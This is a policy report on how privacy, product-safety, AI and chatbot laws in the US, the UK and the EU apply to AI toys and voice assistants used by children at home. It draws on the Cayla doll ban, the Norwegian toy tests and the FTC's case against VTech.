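# Regulating AI agents that interact with children in the family home

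## Talking toys, voice assistants and home robots: who is involved and which laws reach them

Children now talk with several kinds of AI system at home. A voice assistant, such as Amazon's Alexa, is software in a speaker, phone or other device that answers spoken requests. An AI toy is a physical toy that holds open-ended conversations using a language model, a program that has learned patterns from vast amounts of text and composes a new reply to whatever someone says to it. Most AI toys are plush animals, dolls or small robots, which makes them embodied agents, meaning AI systems that act through a physical body. Children also use chatbots such as ChatGPT on a phone or a shared family tablet. Few of the rules that now apply to these products were written for conversational AI. Privacy regulators and toy inspectors have mostly applied existing law, and since 2025 some American states have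 added laws specifically about chatbots.

### The products and how common they are

Talking toys are older than language models. Mattel's Hello Barbie, which went on sale in 2015, recorded a child while she held down the doll's belt buckle. The doll sent the recording over Wi-Fi to a server, which picked the best match from thousands of scripted lines. The doll could also bring up a detail from a conversation weeks later. Mattel withdrew it after complaints about hacking and privacy. Today, a language model composes the answer on the spot (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025, *Trouble in Toyland 2025*), so nobody at the company has read it before the child hears it.

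Murray and colleagues at the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, bought four such toys, three of which worked well enough to test. Curio's Grok, a plush rocket with a speaker inside, is marketed for ages 3 to 12 and is unrelated to xAI's chatbot of the same name. Kumma is a teddy bear from the Chinese company FoloToy, which gives no age range. Miko 3 is a small wheeled robot with a screen for a face, for ages 5 to 10. Grok and Kumma cost $99 each and Miko 3 cost $199, within the price range of ordinary birthday presents.

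Voice assistants have been in homes for longer. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research and reports that children often speak politely to the assistants and sometimes describe them as part of the family, and that parents step in to rephrase when the device mishears. Amazon sells a children's version of its speaker, the Echo Dot Kids, with parental controls. Companies have also begun to put language models into voice assistants, which makes a speaker that plays songs on request more like a toy that chats.

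Estimates of how common AI toys are depend on what the survey counts. *AI in the Toy Box* (2026), from Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media for families, draws on a December 2025 survey of 1,004 American parents of children aged eight or under. About one in six had bought an AI toy, and 49% had either bought one or were considering it, according to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026). The British figure for purchases is much higher. *Half of children have AI toys despite safety concerns* (2026), from BSI, the UK's national standards body, reports that half of 1,000 parents said someone had bought their child an AI toy or learning device. But BSI asked about children up to 16 and counted tablets as well as robots, which probably explains most of the difference. The American figure is the better guide to toys in the narrow sense.

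The other devices are more widespread. In a survey covered by the trade magazine Toys n Playthings, 87.4% of families owned a smart speaker or digital assistant (*New research finds parents put off by AI ads and content*). *Digital Childhood Starts at Age Two* (Common Sense Media, 2025) reports that 40% of American children have their own tablet by age two and 58% by age four. In the same year, 29% of parents of children up to eight told Common Sense Media that their child had used AI for school-related learning (THE Journal, *Research*, 2025). Common Sense Media (2026) found that 86% of children aged 9 to 17 use AI and nearly a quarter use it daily. More than four in ten said no parent or guardian had ever talked with them about AI safety.

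### One spoken sentence, from the microphone to the parent's phone

A six-year-old might ask Curio's talking toy Grok why the moon follows the car. Grok is a useful example because Curio, unlike Miko and FoloToy, names its suppliers.

Toys differ in what starts the recording. Kumma records only while a child holds down a button in its paw. Miko 3 starts when it hears the wake word "Hey Miko" and continues for ten seconds after the speaker stops. Grok, a toy rocket, records everything within range whenever it is on. Murray and colleagues discovered this when it joined a conversation that was not directed at it. They consider the button the safest design because the user knows when the toy is recording.

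Curio then uses an outside service to turn the sound into text, so the recording very likely leaves the house before anyone deletes it. Curio's privacy policy lists four outside companies that may collect or keep a child's personal information. One of them, Azure Cognitive Services, is a Microsoft product line that includes speech recognition, so Microsoft is the most likely holder of the audio. Curio says that it keeps "zero audio data" itself and promptly deletes each recording after transcribing it. *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's centre for human-inspired AI (CHIA), describes a Cambridge study which found that AI toys can misunderstand children under five. Any errors in the transcription are recorded as the child's own words.

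Next the text goes to the language model. Software on the toy company's side usually adds instructions about the character the toy should play, along with whatever the parent typed in at set-up. Curio's app, for example, takes the child's age, a list of interests and a free-text prompt. The software also adds earlier conversation, because a language model has no memory of its own between requests. *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) describes ToyTalk, a research system for designing talking toys, which sends the twelve most recent messages and a running summary of what came before with every request. So the company whose model answers the question about the moon may also receive a summary of the child's quarrel with a brother last week.

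The model provider is the company whose language model produces the toy's replies, and it often has no dealings with the family. Curio lists two providers, OpenAI and Perplexity AI. Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o unless its owner chose another model. OpenAI told Murray and colleagues that it permits no one under 13 to use its models. Yet it let toy companies use those models in products for much younger children, on condition that the companies keep minors safe. Checks on that condition appear to be weak. According to Futurism's *Model Behavior*, PIRG later tried to sign up as a developer with several providers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI required little more than an email address and a credit card number, and only Anthropic asked whether the product was for minors. On three of the platforms, the testers then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear, each in under 15 minutes.

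A filter should catch unsuitable replies before the child hears them. Some of the filtering is done through instructions to the model, and some can be done by a separate program that checks the text. This may involve another company, as a Google case study suggests that Miko uses Google's Gemini model for some of its safeguards. OpenAI offers developers tools for detecting harmful content, but Murray and colleagues could not establish whether toy companies have to use them. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) attributes the weakness of these filters to developers training the model on adult material from the internet and adding the child-safety layer afterwards.

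A speech program, which may also belong to an outside company, then turns the approved text into a voice that the toy plays. In a letter about AI toys published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), US senators list third-party text-to-speech, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and outside chatbots as risks to the security of children's data.

Talking toys can leave a written record of a child's conversations. Curio stores transcripts for 90 days unless a parent deletes them sooner. Miko's policy allows the company to use transcripts to improve its voice recognition and to keep biometric data, such as a scan of a child's face, for up to three years. Murray and colleagues found no statement about storage for Kumma.

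The apps on parents' phones differ in how much they show of a child's use. Curio's app shows full transcripts as the child talks. Miko's gives only a summary of use, and it reported 19 minutes in a week when the testers had used the robot for over an hour. FoloToy promised parents a monitoring dashboard, but the testers found that it showed nothing about the child's use. Families also enter their own details through the app, and with Curio, some of these may be held by another outside company, Kids Web Services, which checks that an adult has given permission.

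### What is different about a home

Online privacy rules are easiest to apply when one person holds the account and reads a notice before using it, but a toy in the living room has no single user like this. Common Sense Media found that toys with permanently open microphones pick up background talk and family discussions as well as play, often in bedrooms. A visiting friend or grandmother will not have seen the notice, and the parent who set up the toy has no authority to consent for someone else's child.

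Sharing also makes it hard for the device to know whom it is talking to. *Plural Voices, Single Agent* (Chandra and Navneet, 2025) discusses a household agent that has to choose between a child who likes bright lights and a neurodivergent relative who needs dim ones. Its prototype, which has been through only preliminary tests, tries to weigh such competing needs. A toy that remembers conversations creates a conflict over information, because it may bring up something one sibling confided while another is playing with it. The company could protect siblings' privacy from each other by teaching the toy to recognise voices or faces, but it would then have to collect biometric data, which is more sensitive than the conversations themselves.

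Many of these children cannot read a privacy notice. Curio, for example, markets Grok from age three. According to Common Sense Media, children aged five and under cannot reliably tell an AI from a real person, so a spoken warning may not help much either. Older children know more but may still not understand these devices. Dangol and colleagues cite research in which children worried about voice assistants but often did not understand how the devices listen to, record and store children's speech.

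The parent chooses the toy, enters the child's details, gives legal consent, pays any subscription and supervises. These roles can be hard to combine. A parent can read a transcript only if somebody has kept one, but in Common Sense Media's survey 42% of parents wanted an AI toy to save no data. In the same survey, 27% would accept storage if they could view and delete the data, and 19% would accept it only if the data stayed on the device. Parents may not supervise in person either. In the BSI survey, 54% said they were likely to let their child play with an AI toy unsupervised, slightly more than would let the child play outside on the street (51%). A third of American parents whose children use AI toys did not know whether the toy had ever said something inappropriate.

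### Four kinds of law

The cases involve privacy law, design codes, product safety law and chatbot law. A single talking bear can fall under all four, but the laws differ in whom they bind and what triggers them.

| Law | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy law: COPPA (United States) | Online services for children under 13, and other services that know they are collecting data from such a child | Collecting personal information online from a child under 13 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general |
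| Privacy law: GDPR (European Union, with a UK version) | Organisations that decide how to use personal data, and suppliers that handle it for them | Handling personal data about anyone, of any age | National data protection authorities; in the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) |
| Design code: the Children's code (United Kingdom) | Online services that under-18s are likely to use | Likely use by children, whether or not the company intends it | The ICO |
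| Product safety law | Manufacturers, importers and sellers | Putting a product on the market | In the US, the Consumer Product Safety Commission; in Europe, national product safety authorities |
| Chatbot law (California's 2025 act) | Operators that offer a companion chatbot to users in the state | What the chatbot is capable of; some duties begin only when the operator knows that the user is a minor | Anyone whom a violation has injured, by suing |

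The FTC implements the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) through a regulation called the COPPA Rule. A company must tell parents what information it collects from their child, how it uses the information and who it shares it with. With narrow exceptions, it must also get verifiable parental consent before collecting anything, using a method reasonably designed to show that the person consenting is the parent, such as a card payment or a signed form. Parents can then see what the company holds, and can order it to delete the information and stop collecting more. The Rule has listed recordings of a child's voice as personal information since 2013, and the FTC's 2025 changes added biometric identifiers such as voiceprints. Toy companies do not dispute that the law covers them, and Curio's *What Is COPPA and How Does It Protect Kids Using AI Toys* tells parents that voices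 and faces count as personal information. But Murray and colleagues could talk to FoloToy's Kumma without giving any consent, both straight from the box and after setting it up on the company's website. A parent who discovers that a toy works without the required consent can complain to the FTC but cannot sue under COPPA.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects adults as well as children, so a grandmother whose voice a toy records has rights against the company. A parent who uses the toy for purely household purposes has no duties under the regulation. The company needs one of six legal grounds, such as consent, for each use of personal data. If it relies on consent for an online service offered directly to a child, a parent must give or authorise that consent until the child is 16, or a lower age set by the country, which cannot be below 13. The UK chose 13 and Germany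 kept 16, so a company relying on consent for the same talking robot needs a parent's permission for a 14-year-old in Germany but not in the UK.

Design codes cover a service's default settings, its nudges to keep using it, its profiling of users and the controls it gives parents. The UK's Children's code, formally the Age Appropriate Design Code, counts everyone under 18 as a child. The code has no separate fines, but the ICO and the courts must take it into account when judging whether a company has broken data protection law.

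Product safety law is the oldest of the four, and its inspectors have mostly looked for hazards such as lead and small parts. European and British law requires toys to carry a CE or UKCA mark. BSI explains that the marks show a toy is safe from risks such as choking, and that no widely recognised framework yet covers how the AI in a toy behaves. Manufacturers test toys before selling them, but the AI can change afterwards. Kumma's owners could switch the bear to another language model from a web page, and a model provider can update its model at any time. Almost all of the American regulator's recalls depend on the company's agreement, so it cannot simply take a toy off the market. Business Companion's *Government steps up action to protect children as AI-enabled toys emerge* reports that the British government has asked for evidence on whether toy rules need to change, including for AI toys.

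California's act, one of the new laws on chatbots, defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like replies adapted to the user and can meet the user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. General chatbots such as ChatGPT can qualify, according to *SB 867* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill on toys. A stand-alone smart speaker is exempt if it sustains no relationship across conversations and is unlikely to stir the user's emotions. A speaker that gains a language model and a memory could therefore lose the exemption even if its hardware stays the same. An injured user can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

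### Evolving capacities

The age limits in these laws are all fixed numbers, whereas the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child ties parental guidance to the child's evolving capacities. Parents have the right and the duty to guide their child, but their direction should give way as the child matures. The convention also gives the child a right to privacy. The UK and every EU country have ratified it; the United States has signed but not ratified it. Under COPPA, by contrast, a parent has the same right to see the data a toy company holds on a twelve-year-old as on a four-year-old, and when the child turns thirteen, the law stops protecting data collected from then on.

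## The Cayla doll: Germany's ban and the European product rules that followed

My Friend Cayla, a talking doll for children aged four and over, went on sale in Germany in 2014. It was made by Genesis Toys, a company in Los Angeles. Cayla had no language model. The doll contained a Bluetooth microphone and a speaker, and an app on a parent's phone sent the child's words to a speech-recognition server, searched Wikipedia or a weather site for an answer and played it through the doll. In February 2017 Germany's network regulator banned Cayla. The doll itself was illegal under German law, so the regulator did not have to show that Genesis had misused a recording or failed to get a parent's consent. The EU has since adopted cybersecurity, toy and AI rules that would regulate a doll like Cayla in other ways, though several of them do not apply yet.

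### What the Norwegian tests found

The evidence came from the Norwegian Consumer Council's *#Toyfail* (2016), a report on Cayla, Mattel's Hello Barbie, and i-Que, a robot from the same company as Cayla. The council read the toys' terms and privacy policies and hired a consultancy, Bouvet, to test the toys.

Any phone could connect to Cayla without a code or a button press on the doll, a flaw that a pairing button would have fixed. The phone treated the doll as a hands-free headset, so someone could connect one phone, ring it from another, and then listen to the room and talk to the child. Bouvet's *Investigation of privacy and security issues with smart toys* (2016) reported that a phone that had never paired with the doll could connect from up to 13 metres away in the open, and one that had paired before could connect from 20 metres. Through double glazing, a new phone had to be within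 about a metre. From behind a concrete wall, a new phone could not connect at all, but a previously paired one could. A babysitter who had once connected a phone was therefore a more likely eavesdropper than a stranger in the street, although Bouvet used ordinary phones and pointed out that stronger transmitters exist.

Genesis had warning of the flaw from early 2015, when the security firm Pen Test Partners demonstrated it. Cayla's British distributor dismissed the demonstration as an isolated case that had required specialists, and Genesis told the Wall Street Journal that it had fixed the vulnerabilities. Nearly two years later, the Norwegian testers found the connection still open, and a new version of the doll, Party Time Cayla, had the same fault.

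The council also found that while Cayla was recording, the app uploaded data to an address in Burlington, Massachusetts, where the speech-recognition company Nuance Communications had its main offices. The files were encrypted, but the testers inferred from their size that they were audio. Nuance's privacy policy let the company use what it collected for marketing. It also told anyone under 18 not to send information about themselves, an instruction a four-year-old could not follow while talking to the doll. Genesis seemed to receive no data, although its terms allowed it to collect the data and show targeted advertisements.

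Cayla also had scripted lines about commercial products. The doll would tell a child how much she loved Disney's *The Little Mermaid*, and the company behind the app had a licensing agreement with Disney. The council said this was in effect product placement and thought it might break the rules on advertising to children. Norwegian families could not easily discover the scripted lines, which were buried in the app, or the data sharing, which was buried in the terms of several companies.

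The council was also concerned about parents' access to recordings, this time citing Hello Barbie. Mattel gave parents a web page where they could play back what their child had said to the doll and share it on Facebook. The council doubted that this respected the child's privacy, and worried that a toy friend that records private conversations teaches children to accept surveillance.

### Why the doll was illegal in Germany

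The Bundesnetzagentur (2017), Germany's telecommunications regulator, announced the ban on 17 February 2017. It relied on section 90 of the Telecommunications Act, which parliament first passed in 1986 to target bugging devices. *§ 90 TKG*, a German lawyer's article on the case (Schwenke, 2017), explains that lawmakers were thinking of cigarette lighters and ballpoint pens with microphones inside. Secretly recording a private conversation was already a crime, but victims seldom find out and can seldom prove who did it, so parliament banned the devices as well.

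Applied to Cayla, the argument runs in four steps.

The doll must be equipment that transmits. This is easy to satisfy, because Bluetooth counts, as would Wi-Fi or a mobile connection.

To be banned in Germany, a device must also look like something else, or its maker must have disguised it as an everyday object. A tiny microphone is legal, even if someone hides it behind a curtain. Phones are not covered because everyone knows they can record. In 2017 few people expected a doll to contain a microphone, and Schwenke thinks the case for treating the doll as disguised is even stronger when judged by what children know, since they are its usual users.

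The device's disguise or the way it works must also make it particularly suitable for listening to private speech without the speaker noticing. The danger of eavesdropping is enough, so the agency did not have to find a family that someone had actually eavesdropped on.

The last step is awkward because Schwenke reads the section as covering only devices intended for secret listening, and Genesis had plainly built Cayla to chat with children. In its 2017 summary of the test, the agency mentioned only suitability. Parliament has since settled much of the difficulty. The ban is now in section 8 of a separate statute on privacy in telecommunications and digital services, the TDDDG. Under the second paragraph, in the translation given in DATUREX's *§ 8 TDDDG Misuse of Telecommunications Installations*, a device counts as intended for secret listening if the person affected cannot clearly recognise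 the listening function during normal use. A maker's good intentions are therefore little help.

A device that meets the test is illegal to make, sell, import or own. In 2017, doing any of these deliberately carried a maximum penalty of two years in prison. Makers and sellers, but not owners, could also face up to a year for negligence. The current law makes exceptions for people such as officials with a permit, bailiffs, couriers, and finders or heirs who hand the device over. It makes no exception for consent, so a parent who had read and accepted all of Genesis's terms still owned a banned device.

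The German approach is very different from privacy law, in which a parent's permission can make the collection of a child's speech lawful. It has an advantage in a shared home, because section 8 protects anyone within range, including visitors for whom no parent can consent. It also takes the decision away from parents. The agency told parents to destroy the doll (Conradis, 2017, *Regulator tells parents to destroy 'spy' doll*). However, it asked shops for no customer data and planned no proceedings against families, though prosecutors remained free to decide for themselves.

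Nine months later, in November 2017, the Bundesnetzagentur (2017) used the same law to ban the sale of children's smartwatches that let parents use an app to listen secretly to whatever was going on around the child. Some parents had used the watches to listen to teachers during lessons. Here the law protected the child, the teacher and the rest of the class from the parent. Few rules on children's devices anywhere protect a child from a parent in this way. The law covers only secret listening, though, and does not stop a parent from reading transcripts from a toy that records openly.

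### A light, a button or an open microphone

The Bundesnetzagentur (2024) has since explained that the ban applies to smart products that can both record sound or images without people noticing and send the recording to other devices over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Robot vacuum cleaners, pet feeders and smart glasses can all meet both conditions. The agency advises buyers to check that a product gives a visible or audible signal while recording, and that nobody can access its microphone wirelessly without being detected. In an earlier Christmas warning, the Bundesnetzagentur (2021) asked whether the person being recorded knows about the transmission and controls it. That year the agency pursued more than 4,600 banned products.

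A light alone does not settle the matter. Cayla's necklace lit up when the microphone was on, but Schwenke reports that the app had a setting to turn the light off, and that with some Android phones it did not come on at all. A light that a parent can disable does not protect a child from that parent, or a visitor from the household.

A toy bear would probably be legal in Germany if it had a light that nobody could switch off and a microphone that worked only while someone squeezed its paw. Schwenke considers a device with a button or a clear signal to be outside the ban. FoloToy's Kumma has that kind of button, as did Hello Barbie. Bouvet found that Hello Barbie's microphone was physically wired to the button, so a hacker could not switch it on remotely. People could still argue about who "the person affected" is. A three-year-old may squeeze the paw because the bear then answers, without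 knowing that the squeeze starts a recording, and a visiting aunt sees only a child cuddling a toy. The light helps the aunt if she knows what it means. An audible tone, or a toy that announces itself, would be legally safer for the maker.

Wake words, which Miko 3 uses, are harder to judge. Schwenke accepts them as long as the device recognises them without sending sound to the company, the owner cannot replace them with an everyday word, and the device rarely activates by mistake. An inspector would have to test these conditions. Miko 3 also goes on recording for ten seconds, which could capture someone in a busy kitchen who never spoke to it.

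The toys most likely to be banned are those with a permanently open microphone, such as Curio's Grok. Unless Grok makes it obvious that it is recording, the case against it looks much like the case against Cayla. Grok also connects directly to the internet, while Cayla connected through a phone.

The ban depends on what people expect an object to do. As talking toys become common, a maker can argue that everyone knows a plush rocket may listen, just as everyone knows a phone can record. The argument is less convincing for small children, but it could still weaken the ban over time.

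Schwenke notes that the rule also does not cover a device that turns speech into text by itself and cannot transmit the sound. In 2017 he thought such toys unlikely because speech recognition needed too much computing power, but small devices can now do it. On his reading, a bear that transcribed everything on its own chip and sent only the text would escape the ban even though it passed on every word the family had said. Section 8 does not cover what happens after an open recording, which is left to other laws. A bear whose light always shows when it is recording could keep transcripts for years, send them to five companies, advertise to the child or tell her something dangerous without breaching section 8.

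### France and the United States

France acted against the same doll under data protection law. Its data protection authority, the CNIL, carried out online inspections in January and November 2017 and sent a questionnaire to the Hong Kong company of the doll's maker, Genesis, according to Privacy International's *French DPA demands security fixes to connected toys*. The CNIL found that the lack of security violated people's privacy and that the company had not told users what happened to their data. It gave Genesis two months to comply and published the notice because children were involved.

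Germany had banned the doll, but the French notice left Genesis free to make it lawful. In its account of the case, *The over-connected doll, a Toy Story gone awry* (2018), the law firm CMS stresses that a notice of this kind is not a penalty, and that a company that complies in time faces none. CMS also raises a question that neither regulator's case depended on. A mother might connect to the doll to keep an eye on her daughter, and the firm asks how a child can develop a personality of her own if she cannot whisper a secret to her favourite toy. A secure password would not prevent this danger, because it comes from a well-meaning parent who would have the password.

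According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Genesis dealt with several of the points and the authority checked its claims. The authority then closed the file because use of the toys no longer involved processing data covered by the French act. So the notice stopped the data processing, but it established little about how a talking toy should work and set no standard for other makers.

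In the United States, the complaint produced even less. In December 2016 the privacy group EPIC and three other organisations asked the FTC to act against Genesis and Nuance under COPPA. Genesis did ask for a parent's agreement, but many children could have completed this step themselves, since the user only had to accept the terms and solve a simple sum, according to the legal blog Internet and Technology Law. EPIC (2017) reported in January that the FTC had promised to "carefully review" the complaint. In June the FTC updated its guidance to make clear that COPPA covers connected toys (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Sen. Warner Applauds FTC's Updated Guidance On Protecting Children's Personal Data*, 2017). That month it also told Warner that its rules prevented it from revealing whether it was investigating Genesis.

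A second referral to the FTC followed in July, when the advertising industry's watchdog for children's marketing passed on the matter because Genesis had given no substantive answer to its questions about consent, security and the "Kid Safe Internet" label on the box (BBB National Programs, *CARU Refers Genesis Toys, Maker of Cayla 'Connected' Doll, to FTC*, 2017). By 18 December 2017, a year after the original complaint, the FTC had still announced no action (Consumer Federation of America, *Consumer and Privacy Groups Demand Action on Toys That Spy on Children*, 2017). Target and Toys "R" Us did stop selling the toys, and Walmart said that it would, although the doll was still on its website that autumn. Amazon kept selling them. The only lasting federal result was the guidance, which confirmed the reading of COPPA that underlies the FTC's later cases about toys that leaked children's data.

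### The EU rules that came afterwards

*German regulator bans spying doll Cayla*, from the European consumer group BEUC, urged other EU countries to copy the ban and argued that EU product law had to be updated to address hacking and spying. The Norwegian Consumer Council had already identified the gap in the law. The 2009 Toy Safety Directive covers physical, chemical, electrical, fire, hygiene and radiation hazards but has no requirements for digital security. A doll that strangers could listen through could therefore carry a CE mark without breaching toy law.

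Four EU laws now fill parts of that hole.

| Law | Provision that matters for a talking toy | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) | Article 5(1)(b): ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age | 2 February 2025 |
| Radio Equipment Directive (2014/53/EU), through Delegated Regulation 2022/30 | Article 3(3)(d), (e) and (f): network protection, privacy and fraud | 1 August 2025 |
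| AI Act | Article 50(1): people must know that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) | Article 14: reporting of exploited weaknesses and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Article 13 and Annex I: secure design and updates | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act | Article 6(1): high-risk AI in products such as toys | 2 August 2028, after a postponement agreed in 2026 |
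| Toy Safety Regulation (2025/2509) | Article 5: safety requirements, including mental health | 1 August 2030 |

Most of these laws check compliance in the same way. The maker assesses its own product, usually by following harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the European Commission has accepted as proof that a product meets a legal requirement. If the standards do not cover a requirement, or the maker does not follow them, the maker must have the product assessed by a notified body, an independent testing organisation that a national government has approved. How much outside scrutiny a toy gets therefore depends heavily on which standards exist.

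The Radio Equipment Directive covers nearly everything with a wireless connection, and Article 3(3) lets the Commission activate extra requirements for particular types of product. In 2022 it activated three that deal with cybersecurity. Internet-connected devices must not harm the network, and if they can transfer money they must guard against fraud. Internet-connected devices that handle personal data must protect the user's privacy, and toys that handle such data must do so even if they never connect to the internet. The rules were due to apply in August 2024, but the Commission delayed them by a year to give the standards bodies more time.

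Cayla's open pairing would fail the privacy requirement today. The relevant standard, EN 18031-2, covers access control and authentication. When the Commission accepted the standard for toys, it added a condition that makers cannot rely on it if a toy's access controls leave out the parent or guardian, and must go to a notified body instead. EU product law rarely gives parents a role of their own, but here it gives them control over access to the device. The condition does not limit what parents may then listen to or read.

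The Cyber Resilience Act goes further because its duties continue after the sale. A maker must fix weaknesses without delay and provide security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. It must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a weakness, and give a fuller notification within 72 hours. Under these rules Genesis could not legally have left the 2015 flaw open until late 2016. The reporting duty alone would not have helped much, because Pen Test Partners had demonstrated the flaw, but no criminal was known to have exploited it.

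Annex III of the act lists internet-connected toys that can talk or film among its "important" products. Makers may assess these toys' compliance themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards or an equivalent scheme. The act also covers a toy company's own servers if the toy cannot work without them. A language model that the company rents from OpenAI or another provider probably falls outside this rule, but the company must still take care in choosing its suppliers.

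The new Toy Safety Regulation, which replaces the 2009 directive, entered into force in January 2026 and will apply from August 2030. For children's conversations with toys, the important change is that health now expressly includes mental health. Before selling a digital toy, a maker will have to consider in a written safety assessment whether the toy could damage a child's mental health. The regulation does not list things that a toy may not say, and it leaves the AI itself to the AI Act. Until 2030, the General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, can cover risks that toy law leaves out. Its Article 6 requires companies to take account of functions that learn and evolve.

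The rules' effect will depend largely on how testers measure harm to a child's mind. Laboratories can check whether a teddy bear's eye comes off under a set force, but no comparable test exists for whether a talking bear encourages a lonely six-year-old to prefer it to other children. If the standards bodies have not written a standard for this by 2030, makers will probably have to take talking toys to notified bodies, whose staff will have to judge the harm without a settled method.

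**The AI Act.** To enforce the ban in Article 5(1)(b), a regulator would have to prove three things. The AI system must exploit a weakness that comes from a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It must materially distort the person's behaviour, whether or not the maker intended it. And it must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. In its 2025 guidelines on the banned practices, the Commission gives the example of an AI toy that keeps children playing by offering praise and digital rewards for completing riskier and riskier challenges, such as climbing furniture. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

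The example is clear because the child could break an arm. A bear that sounds hurt when a child wants to stop playing is a harder case. It plausibly exploits a young child's belief that the bear has feelings, and it changes what she does. But another twenty minutes of play is not obviously significant harm, and a regulator might need evidence of effects over months. The ban will probably cover the worst toys but not ordinary toys that act clingy for commercial reasons.

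Article 6(1) sets two conditions for high-risk status, and not every AI toy meets both. The AI must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, including those on toys and radio equipment, or be such a product itself. The law must also require a third party to assess the product before sale. The act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health or safety. A filter that stops a toy bear from telling a child how to light a match fits that definition well. The language model behind the bear arguably fits too, because its failure could endanger the child.

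The second condition excludes most toys from the high-risk category. A maker that follows harmonised standards in full can normally assess its toy without a notified body, and then, on the natural reading, the AI is not high-risk, however young the customers are. A toy becomes high-risk mainly because standards are missing or the maker has departed from them. Oddly, then, a good standard on mental health could make talking toys safer while also removing them from the high-risk rules. Makers of high-risk toys must manage risks throughout the product's life, with attention to effects on under-18s, and must keep logs, allow human oversight and test for accuracy (Articles 9 to 15). These duties were to apply to products such as toys from August 2027, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agreed to postpone them by a year.

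### Selling a talking bear

Suppose that a company in Shenzhen wants to sell a plush bear for ages three and up in Germany and France in December 2026. The bear has Wi-Fi, a paw button that opens the microphone and a light that shows when it is open. An American model provider composes the replies. The company has to do the following:

1. Find a business in the EU, such as an importer, that will answer for the bear, and print its name and address on the product or packaging. Inspectors do look. In its 2025 market checks, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) listed missing details of the responsible business, along with missing CE marks, among the faults in electronic equipment. The problems it identified that year affected 7.7 million items.
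2. Assess the bear's hazards under Article 18 of the Toy Safety Directive and test it against the toy standards, including those for small parts, flammability and batteries. If the standards cover every hazard, the company can do this itself. Nobody has to test what the bear says.
3. Show that the bear meets the Radio Equipment Directive, including the privacy and network requirements. The company can rely on the EN 18031 standards if parents control access to the bear. Otherwise it needs a notified body.
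4. Make sure that the bear does nothing that Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits, and that families know it is an AI. The law does not say how to tell a three-year-old.
5. Work out its data protection position under the GDPR, which will almost certainly include a written impact assessment, a legal ground for each use of the child's speech and contracts with the suppliers that handle it.
6. Check section 8 of the TDDDG before shipping to Germany. The button and the light should be enough, provided that no setting in the app disables them.
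7. Compile the technical file, sign a declaration that the bear meets EU law, attach the CE mark, and supply warnings and instructions in German and French.

Once the bear is on sale, the company must also report any weakness that attackers are exploiting, as the Cyber Resilience Act has required since September. The company can carry out every step up to the seventh itself, and if it follows the standards, no outsider has to examine the bear before a child talks to it.

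From 11 December 2027 the company must build the bear to the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements, publish how long it will provide updates, and provide them for that period. Because the bear is a talking toy, a notified body must assess it unless it follows the new standards in full. From 2 August 2028 the company must decide whether the bear's AI is high-risk. If it is, the company counts as the provider of the AI system under Article 25(3) of the AI Act, even though another firm trained the language model. The company must then produce the documentation and risk controls, which may be difficult without the model provider's help.

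From 1 August 2030, EU toy safety assessments must also cover the child's mental health. A digital product passport will replace the paper declaration, and customs officers and parents will be able to open this online record by scanning a code on the toy. The passport will show that the company has declared the toy safe, but it will not contain the toy's conversations, so parents will still have to listen to them to learn how it talks to a young child.

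An update that replaces a toy's language model can change how the toy talks. Under existing toy law, makers are expected to take changes in a toy's design or characteristics into account, so a careful company would repeat its safety assessment whenever the model changes. This duty is harder to enforce for toys already sold than for a new batch, because the wording dates from a time when toys did not change after the sale. If the model provider makes the change, the toy company may not know that the toy needs reassessing.

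## VTech, Apitor and Bondu: children's data that leaked or was passed on

In January 2018 the FTC settled its first privacy case about internet-connected toys, against VTech, a Hong Kong maker of electronic learning products. A hacker had stolen VTech's customer data. In September 2025 the FTC acted against Apitor, a robot maker in Shenzhen whose app let another Chinese company collect children's location. In January 2026 two researchers revealed that anyone with a Gmail account could read some 50,000 conversations between children and Bondu's talking plush dinosaur.

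### VTech: a stolen database

VTech's customers downloaded games and e-books from its online platform, Learning Lodge. One of its apps, Kid Connect, let children send text messages, voice recordings and photos to contacts whom a parent had approved. To sign up, parents had to give their full name, home address, email address, a password and a secret question. They also gave the child's name, date of birth and gender, and photos of themselves and the child. By November 2015, according to the FTC (2018), about 2.25 million parents had accounts for nearly 3 million children, including some 638,000 Kid Connect accounts.

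That month VTech first learned from a journalist that a hacker had copied personal information from its network. According to the FTC (2018), the hacker entered through a test version of the site and moved from there to the live one. A report on the mailing list BreachExchange said the hacker claimed to have used SQL injection, a common attack that inserts database commands through an ordinary web form. VTech said the breach affected a total of 5 million accounts and children's profiles in three dozen countries.

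VTech had stored parents' names, addresses and secret questions, and children's usernames, as readable text. It had encrypted the children's photos and voice recordings, but the hacker reached a database that held the decryption keys. Because VTech linked each child's record to the parents' record, someone looking at a child's photo could find the home address.

The government charged VTech with breaking the COPPA Rule in four ways: Kid Connect had no adequate privacy notice online, VTech sent parents no direct notice, it could not tell whether the person registering was a parent or a child, and it did not take reasonable steps to keep children's information secure. The government also charged VTech with deception, because its privacy policy told parents that it would encrypt their registration details in transit "in most cases", but it encrypted none of them. Without that promise, VTech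 could not have faced the deception charge, but it would still have faced the security charge, because COPPA requires every company it covers to take reasonable steps to secure children's information.

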